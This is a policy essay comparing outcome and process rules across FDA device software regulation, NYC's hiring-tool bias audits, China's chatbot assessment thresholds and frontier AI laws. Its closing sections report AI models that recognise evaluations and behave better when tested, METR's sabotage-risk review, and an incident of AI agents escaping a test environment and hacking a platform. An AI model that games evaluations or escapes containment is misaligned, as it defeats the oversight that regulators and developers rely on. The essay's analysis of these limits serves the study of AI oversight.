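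The offer was voluntary. The FDA could have set a limit on the number of errors a tool may find in a pump's code, but that number would have been a poor proxy for safety. The tool had missed 36 of the 118 known bugs in the device that Anderson described, and no search for coding errors would reveal that a screen leaves nurses unsure whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A maker could also have rewritten its code to avoid warnings without making the pump safer.

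The FDA published draft guidance asking infusion pump makers for a safety case, a structured argument of the kind Britain requires from offshore oil operators. It issued the final version on 2 December 2014. A safety case makes claims about the device, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. For example, a maker might claim that its pump never counts one key press as two. It could argue that the software ignores a second signal that arrives too quickly to be deliberate, and support this with an analysis of the code and thousands of test presses on worn keypads.

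The FDA listed dozens of hazards and possible causes, including key bounce and several coding errors, but told makers to look for others in their own designs. It also recommended that makers argue separately that their list of hazards was complete. Reviewers would compare the maker's arguments with reports of problems with pumps already in use. Although the evidence includes performance tests, this is a process rule because a maker has to show that it found and controlled its hazards, not that its pump meets a particular failure rate.

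Fu recommended something similar at the time, which he called regulating software by "outcome measures" instead of prescribing technology. He meant that makers should choose meaningful claims for each device and prove them. He recognised that such proof is only as meaningful as the claims. An agency therefore needs people who can notice a missing claim, and Fu wrote that the FDA's device centre employed few software experts.

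In August 2010, an FDA branch chief said that pump makers' early safety cases had not been particularly successful, according to Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). The agency then studied 30 submissions from April 2010 to August 2012. It reported in its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* that makers took longer to answer its questions, but that it cleared more pumps and makers withdrew fewer submissions. The FDA's own review time did not change significantly. Perhaps the safety cases helped reviewers explain what was missing, so that more makers could fix it. These figures do not measure injuries, so they do not show whether the cleared pumps were safe.

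Starting in November 2011, the agency also inspected all 20 registered companies making infusion pumps. It went back to those with serious problems until they corrected them, and reported that its inspection findings improved overall.

In 2010 the FDA intended to turn the draft guidance into a binding regulation, but the 2014 guidance was still only a set of recommendations, and a maker could propose another approach. Makers had some reason to follow it anyway, because one that ignored it still had to persuade the same reviewers that its pump was safe enough to sell. The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a request for approval to collect the information, states that an assurance case requires makers to explain how and why their device meets its safety requirements.

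### The attempt to certify developers

In July 2017 the FDA began the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, to test a different approach to software. The FDA would appraise a company's general ability to make good software. A company that did well could get a shorter review, or perhaps none, for some new products, and the FDA would then monitor how those products performed in use. The appraisal was a form of process regulation, while the monitoring could have supported outcome rules.

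RAPS's *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health* lists the nine companies that took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. FDA staff visited each company for two days to learn which of its practices led to good software and how to measure them.

*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that the FDA collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance and sorted them into nine groups, such as complaints, defects, security, and "rollbacks" (withdrawing an update and restoring the previous version). The agency found that data on how well a company's processes worked were more informative than its written procedures alone. It also distinguished companies that could show they followed a process from those that could point to a case where their data had led them to improve a device,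 whereas a documentation rule would treat both as compliant.

To test Pre-Cert, the FDA first applied it to products it had already reviewed. It then planned to review new products twice. The ordinary review would be binding, and the second would use a mock submission that combined an appraisal of the company with a shorter review of the product. If the mock submissions had given reviewers enough information to make sound decisions, the agency would have had some evidence that Pre-Cert worked.

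The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 without getting that far, and concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more persons, so the FDA had limited the pilot to nine companies. It could also use only the De Novo route, and few of the companies' products were suitable for it. Any special controls it wrote for a participant's product would have applied to every later product of that type, including those of companies it had never appraised. The FDA also couldn't make participants provide information that the law didn't already require. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.

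The FDA also had trouble with the appraisal method. It had deliberately started without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to base decisions on. Reviewers who hadn't taken part in an appraisal found that a short summary of it raised more questions than it answered. The agency thought it would need specially trained teams to make appraisals consistent. A company with excellent engineers can still build a detector that misses too many cases, and the FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviewing the product's clinical performance and security for all moderate-risk devices.

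The FDA said it stopped because it lacked legal authority, but new powers would not have been enough. It had not worked out what a passing appraisal looked like or which products could safely go without review. The agency also had some interest in stressing the legal obstacles, since it was asking Congress for a new law. But it did not invent this reason at the end, because a roadmap it published in 2020 already included a step for identifying what statutory authority it would need. Steve Silverman, who used to run compliance for the FDA's device centre, also argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves another try and more support from Congress.

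The plan to monitor products after release would have needed better data than the FDA had when Fu studied its records. He found only 372 adverse event reports that cited software problems, although manufacturers recalled devices for software faults more than 500 times in the same period. A congressional witness had testified that malicious software compromised over 122 medical devices at the Department of Veterans Affairs in 14 months, yet the FDA's database contained no genuine report of a security problem. An agency that relied on such reports could easily conclude that devices were safe when their problems had gone unreported. Under Pre-Cert, companies would have supplied more detailed data from the software itself, which might have solved part of this problem, but only if they reported honestly.

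### Approving updates in advance

The FDA designed Pre-Cert partly to handle frequent software updates. A company may want to retrain an AI system every few months, and a new submission each time would be slow for the company and tedious for reviewers. The FDA now has a narrower solution, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes certain future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the original product. If a later change fits the plan, the company can release it without another submission.

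Apple's blood pressure feature came with such a plan. In its clearance letter, the FDA warned that Apple must make a new submission if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that greatly changes what the feature is for. Selling the changed version without a new submission would break the law. IDx-DR had an earlier, more limited version of such a plan in 2018, a protocol for deciding which changes were big enough to need a new submission.

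A plan usually combines a process with test thresholds. Suppose the maker of an eye-disease detector wants to retrain it on photographs from a new camera. The process could specify where the new photographs come from, who grades them, and how the maker keeps test patients out of the training data. The thresholds could allow a release only if the new version reaches a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 82.5 per cent. If the maker also wanted the detector to identify glaucoma, it would need a new submission because the plan doesn't cover that disease.

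The thresholds would mean little without the process. A version that really detects 80 per cent of cases has about a 3 per cent chance of passing an 85 per cent threshold with 198 patients. If the maker tried 20 such versions, each on a new group of that size, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly 50 per cent. The plan therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or require a final test on patients whose data the maker has not used before. Apple did something like this for its feature, holding back one set of data until it had stopped changing the algorithm.

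A change control plan thus lets the FDA apply an outcome test to products that don't exist yet. It also counters the argument that software changes too fast for outcome rules, at least where a company can repeat a test cheaply. For pump software, where no affordable test would reveal the rarest failures, a plan would have to rely more on process.

Such plans could also save work for an agency with fewer people. The FDA lost staff in 2025, the year in which it reviewed Apple's feature. It cleared the feature 202 days after receiving the submission on 21 February, including any time Apple spent answering questions. One review isn't enough to tell whether the losses slowed the agency or made its reviewers less thorough. But the outcome evidence and the process duties both remained in place, and the quality regulation of February 2026 added an explicit duty to manage risk. At first, a shortage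 of reviewers would be more likely to limit the questions they ask than to change the text of a rule.

### Private assessors in Europe

In Europe, private organizations called notified bodies assess most of the riskier devices before they go on sale. Manufacturers choose and pay these bodies, and national authorities authorize them and are supposed to supervise them. Notified bodies, more than national authorities, therefore need the skill to judge a clinical study or a hazard analysis.

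European device makers commonly use ISO 13485, the standard the FDA adopted in 2026, for their quality systems. This counts somewhat against the capacity view, because public and private assessors with very different resources now apply much the same process rule. The United States might also make more use of private assessors. Fu recommended that experts independent of the maker review device software, and the FDA suggested in its Pre-Cert report that third parties it had accredited could help appraise companies.

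### What the FDA's record supports

The type of risk explains most of the differences in whether the FDA sets outcome or process requirements. For IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, FDA reviewers wanted a count of missed cases and, in the same submission, a hazard analysis of how its software might fail. The reviewers had the same skill and legal powers for both, but only missed cases were common enough to count.

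Legal authority mattered most in Pre-Cert, where the FDA had willing companies and several years to experiment but could not require the data it wanted. It also mattered for the quality rules, since Congress authorised design controls before the FDA added them. Neither case shows that the FDA chose process rules because it lacked the skill to test outcomes.

Infusion pumps come closest to a test of what happens when a regulator's technical capacity rises. The FDA's engineers had learned to use static analysis on device software to investigate failures, and they published work on it by 2008, two years before the agency drafted its new pump guidance. That timing is consistent with the capacity view, but the guidance was not an outcome rule. The FDA asked makers for a fuller account of their hazards and had reviewers challenge it, as the reversed view predicts for an agency that becomes more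 expert. The 87 recalls already gave the agency a strong reason to act, so the engineers may have influenced what it asked for more than its decision to ask.

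## Early AI laws on hiring, high-risk uses and chatbots

The FDA already had engineers and a software laboratory when it asked pump makers for safety cases, but most of the authorities that enforce the first AI laws started with neither. The capacity view therefore predicts that these laws will contain mostly process rules, except where a result is easy to measure.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

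The EU AI Act of 2024 applies many of its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products covered by other EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams. Most of the duties fall on the company that develops and sells the system. The table shows the main duties for a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants.

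| Duty | What the company must do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the program against thresholds the company has set beforehand | Process |
| Data governance | Check the training data for gaps and bias, and use data that represent the relevant people well enough | Process |
| Technical file | Describe the design, data, tests and performance, and keep the description up to date | Documentation, unless somebody judges the contents |
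| Logging | Build the program so that it records events automatically | Design |
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level and state it in the instructions | Outcome, but with no number |
| Quality system | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data and reporting incidents | Process |
| Conformity assessment | Check that the program and the quality system meet the requirements, then sign a declaration | Process |

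IDx also set thresholds before it tested its eye-disease detector, but FDA reviewers then decided whether the results were good enough. The Act lets a company that makes a hiring program do its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside the company has to make that decision before the program goes on sale. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess certain biometric systems and products that already needed an outside assessment.

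Coglianese and Crum argue against fixed "guardrails", and they count the data duty as one because it sets a mandatory standard for the data's "statistical properties". But the Act gives no figure for these properties, so an inspector would still have to judge whether the company had good reason to think its data were suitable.

The accuracy duty comes closest to an outcome rule, but the Act doesn't specify whether, for example, a program that picks the better of two applicants 70 per cent of the time is accurate enough. It requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, and it relies on the European standards bodies for technical detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in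 October 2025, covered quality management, which is a process duty. That month CEN and CENELEC adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. With the standards late, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. The delay gives the capacity view some support, since lawmakers preferred to wait until somebody had worked out how companies could comply. But the lack of capacity was mostly at private standards bodies, and companies had also lobbied for more time.

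Even a finished accuracy standard may specify only how a company should choose a measure and report the result, not how good the result has to be. The risk view would also predict this, because a single required level of accuracy would hardly suit both a program that ranks applicants and one that marks exams.

The Act lets national authorities demand documents, training data and, under certain conditions, source code. Lawmakers granted these powers without waiting for the authorities to build the capacity to use them, and ordered member states to provide enough money and enough staff who understand AI.

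Inexperience also can't fully explain the Act's process duties, because older regulators rely on similar ones. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Microsoft-funded project, compares the Act with data protection law and with British rules for online content and financial services. Under all four, firms comply mainly through internal governance. They identify risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them.

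Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work well for AI agents. A firm can't plan for behaviour it can't foresee, and an agent's behaviour may drift as it interacts with other systems. Knowledge is also split between the developer, which may know how its AI model tends to fail, and its customers, who know how they will use it. A regulator that chooses process rules because it can't test an agent may find that the firm can't write a good hazard analysis either.

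### How New York City measures bias

New York City's hiring law is a clearer test of the capacity view because it concerns a result that anyone with the data can calculate. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

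The auditor has to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
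| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other pass mark. According to DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without violating this law, although it might well violate anti-discrimination laws that other agencies enforce.

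This is a documentation rule, judged by what an employer must show. The record must contain a measured outcome, but the employer complies whatever the measurement is. A lack of technical skill among regulators doesn't easily explain why the law has no outcome rule, since an official can compare a published ratio with 0.8 in a few seconds.

Choosing a fair pass mark would take more skill. In the example, selecting one more of the 17 Native American women would have raised their group's ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. These women make up less than 1 per cent, so an auditor could lawfully omit the only ratio below 0.8 in the department's full example from the summary.

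When a tool scores applicants, the published impact ratio can also miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. The auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 18 of them are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate, but the published ratio is still 0.92.

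Employers can also pool their data. For example, ten employers might use the same tool, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If nine of them select 50 men and 50 women, and the tenth selects 50 men and 25 women, the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5. It could still publish the pooled ratio of 0.95, provided it had given its data to the auditor.

These difficulties may have been a reason to leave out a pass mark, although DCWP's published explanation of its rules doesn't mention them. The rules leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, lists open questions that include how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. DCWP doesn't approve auditors or set requirements for test data or statistical significance.

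### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, looked at what employers did in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers had drawn 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates.

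| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have sent notices only to people who applied, and the students did not apply. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

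The law's definition of a covered tool causes much of this uncertainty. Under the department's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight may fall outside the law, while one that uses the same tool but gives its score the most weight is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York in order to comply.

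The published audits looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told the researchers' colleagues in interviews that many tools on the market fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Publishing a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, which the researchers calculated could reach at most $547,500 a year. The published ratios therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

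### The audit of the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, and called the city's 311 information line with test complaints. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that 75 per cent of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post from a consultancy that sells bias audits, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two real complaints in the period.

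The auditors also repeated one of the department's own reviews, which had found one problem among 32 companies that had published bias audits. The auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. They called these violations potential because nobody had fully investigated them. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so neither shows how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

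A lack of expertise explains part of this record. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's then commissioner told the City Council that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources to fill the gap. The Council had apparently not matched the law to what the department could do.

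But the department also left capacity unused. The Comptroller found that when it reviewed the 32 companies, the department used neither its investigation workbook nor the technical staff at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, who had already advised on the rules. State auditors, whose main job is not AI, found far more problems in the same material. The department could probably have caught some of the problems it missed with only a checklist and more time. It said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

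The sources disagree about whether the department lacked the power to investigate proactively. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no such power. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's account, notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The Comptroller's finding is the more direct evidence because the auditors examined the department's enforcement from the inside. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints, which looks more like a choice about resources than a lack of power.

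The law's narrow drafting is probably the main reason so few audits were published, since an employer can avoid the law by changing how much weight it gives a score. The department's lack of skill and poor use of available help better explain why it overlooked faults in the audits it did read. Only the drafting can explain why a bad ratio has no consequence, because the law set no pass mark for even an expert agency to enforce.

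Changes in the city since then offer a rough test of both views. Sam Levine became commissioner in 2026, and WilmerHale reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. A May 2026 bill would add an office for AI complaints, which Hoodline says could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. If greater capacity leads to outcome rules, the city should eventually propose a minimum impact ratio. If the reversed view is right, the department will start rejecting poor audits under the existing law. So far the Council has banned personalised pricing, which is closer to a design rule because it restricts what firms may do.

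### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Its process rules required companies that used such systems to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

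The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026. The replacement, due to apply from 1 January 2027, drops the risk management programmes and yearly assessments. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system is involved in a decision about them, explain decisions that go against them, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review.

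Companies had objected to the original law's cost and scope from the start, and the governor had signed it with reservations. The legislature changed the law before the attorney general had enforced any of it, so enforcement experience can't have prompted the change. Like the 2026 federal guidance on bank models, the change removed process duties without adding an outcome rule in their place.

### China's pass rates for chatbots

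China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment from services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most chatbots. In early 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a technical document, TC260-003, on what the assessment should contain. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

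TC260-003 lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", including content that undermines national unity or the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Providers must write banks of test questions and meet fixed thresholds on samples from them.

| Test | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
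|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

These are outcome rules with numerical thresholds. The two refusal tests are like sensitivity and specificity for medical software, since a chatbot that refused every question would pass the first and fail the second. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't simply block those subjects.

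The sample of 1,000 is large enough to detect a chatbot that falls slightly short. A chatbot that answers 88 per cent of such questions acceptably would have only about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 90 per cent in the sample. But the provider writes the questions and could train the chatbot on them. The diesel engine makers had the same advantage when they knew the laboratory test in advance.

The authorities reduce this advantage by asking their own questions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, were testing companies' AI models before release, with many questions about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said that the company had failed the first time without a clear reason, and that the whole process took months. Providers therefore have to satisfy more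 than the published pass rates. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

TC260-003 also has process duties, such as keeping records of where training data came from, and it sets limits for the data themselves. At least 96 per cent of items must be acceptable when people check a random sample of at least 4,000.

Capacity explains part of China's choice. Its authorities had supervised online content for years before chatbots appeared, and internet companies employed many moderators and kept lists of banned terms. This capacity existed for another purpose before the rule was written, so it could have influenced the choice. New York's consumer department had no comparable experience with hiring software.

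But the results were much easier to measure because the aim was to control content. If the Chinese authorities regard a forbidden sentence as harmful in itself, they can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, without using a proxy or showing that the answer later injured anyone. A European authority checking whether a hiring program treats people fairly has to find out what happened to many applicants and what would have happened under another method. The Chinese authorities also define what counts as acceptable, so nobody can use later events to show that their test was wrong.

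A regulator's choice of rules also depends on its legal authority. A skilled American regulator could easily write a test of whether chatbots give politically acceptable answers, but the First Amendment would almost certainly prevent it from enforcing the test.

The distribution of the questions suggests that the rule's drafters were more concerned with controlling content than with measuring safety in general. The 2,000-question bank must include at least 50 questions on each risk that concerns socialist values or discrimination, but only 20 on each of the others. The 90 per cent pass rate also applies to the sample as a whole. A chatbot could therefore give dangerous answers to every medical question and still pass, if those questions made up less than a tenth of the sample and it answered nearly all the others acceptably.

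## What frontier AI laws require and what public bodies can test

Unlike China's rules for chatbots, the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU set no pass rates. They deal with much rarer harms, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

### Four laws, clause by clause

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Most duties apply to "large" developers, which have yearly revenue above $500 million.

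The 10^26 threshold is easy to check because a developer knows how much computing it has used. But the threshold only determines which models the law covers and doesn't measure how safe they are.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using the model inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone.

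SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, but it allows a fine of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework. Suppose a company's framework says it will add a filter to any model that helps novices with a weapons task in more than 20 per cent of trials. If the company releases a model that scores 30 per cent without the filter, the state's attorney general can sue. The company could instead raise its limit to 40 per cent before the release, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce an outcome rule under SB 53, but only one that the developer wrote and can change. The law also gives a cautious developer a reason to keep its framework vague.

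New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers get only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Government Technology. The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which may write rules to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office might try to use this power to add a test, but a court could doubt that the power covers setting a pass mark, since the Act never mentions one. The Department of Agriculture lost its *Salmonella* limits in court on similar grounds.

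Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes as modelled substantially on the other two states' laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's main addition, a yearly audit by an independent third party, also begins a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other states. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* names the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency as enforcers, while Wilson Sonsini names only the attorney general.

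The EU AI Act sets separate duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents. They must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each new model.

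| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A published document? | Framework and release reports | Framework and release reports | Framework, release reports and audit findings | Summary of training data; most safety documents go to the AI Office |
| A test? | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | Yes, by state-of-the-art methods |
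| A test result? | Published summary | Published summary | Published summary | Documented for the AI Office |
| A result above a legal threshold? | No | No | No | No |
| Who checks? | Emergency office receives reports; attorney general sues | New office in the financial regulator; attorney general sues | Private auditors; attorney general sues | AI Office |
| From when? | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

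All four laws are process rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the California and New York laws with parts of the EU's because they generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Only the EU orders a test. The "state of the art" standard for that test has no fixed meaning, so AI Office officials need to know current methods well enough to tell a developer when its own are out of date.

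### The public bodies that might check

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access and evaluate a model, make a developer withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle other parts of the Act, research funding and industrial policy. It buys in some expertise, and METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, gives it technical assistance.

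Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-equipped public tester. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and by the end of that year it had tested over 30 AI models. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't fine a company or stop a release. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a parliamentary committee chair asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, planned to ask companies whether pre-release testing should be mandatory (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). The minister, Narayan (2026), replied to its chair only that the government was keeping "the full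 range of potential interventions" under consideration.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISSI as tiny and without a permanent leader, and says it has stopped publishing its research. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

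Congress gave the centre's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The centre also relies on private help. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a chemical-risk benchmark with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary, and in September the White House still had not published the testing framework it finalised in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

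The state bodies have the opposite problem. In California, incident reports go to an office that mainly plans for earthquakes and wildfires, and lawsuits are left to the attorney general. New York's parent department has long examined banks and insurers, which may help it judge how a company manages risk, but it has no comparable record of testing AI models.

| Body | Resources | How it gets access to AI models | Power over developers |
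|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, on many tasks | Can require it by law | Can order changes or withdrawal, and fine |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in 2025 | Voluntary agreements | None |
| CAISSI | "Tiny" in November 2026 | Voluntary agreements | None |
| New York office | New, inside a large financial regulator | Mostly sees documents | Can write rules; attorney general sues |
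| California and Illinois emergency agencies | No established AI testing programme | Mostly see documents | Receive reports; attorney general sues |

So the public body best able to test frontier models neither writes nor enforces rules for them, and American enforcers mostly receive documents. Only the AI Office combines real legal power with some ability to test. The one law that requires developers to run a test also has the enforcer with the most technical capacity, as the capacity view would predict. But the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 to carry out the Act, so the law seems to have produced the capacity.

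### What an evaluation can show

An AI model that completes a dangerous task during an evaluation clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. If a model succeeds on average once in 100 attempts, testers who try ten times have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing a success, while a user who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to get one. By the 3/*p* rule, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 per cent. That result would apply only to the instructions and tools they used, and someone with better instructions, extra software or a retrained copy of the model might succeed much more often.

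Time and access limit how thoroughly testers can examine a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to run a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR called its assessment preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

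A model may also detect a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Diesel engine software caused a similar problem for the EPA, but nobody has to program a model to behave this way. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low*, METR raised this concern in its March 2026 review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 per cent of real tasks, but it recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 0.5 per cent of their trials, and would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in 200 trials. If the model never recognised a test, that chance would be about 1 in 28,000. Running more trials would help a little, but making the tests resemble real work would help more. Access to the model's written reasoning, which METR had for Mythos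 5.1, can also help, because the reasoning sometimes includes a suspicion that the task is a test.

Even a good test result goes out of date as developers update their models and people find new ways to use old ones. A test can also become too easy, so that two models both score 99 per cent even though one is far stronger. METR warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

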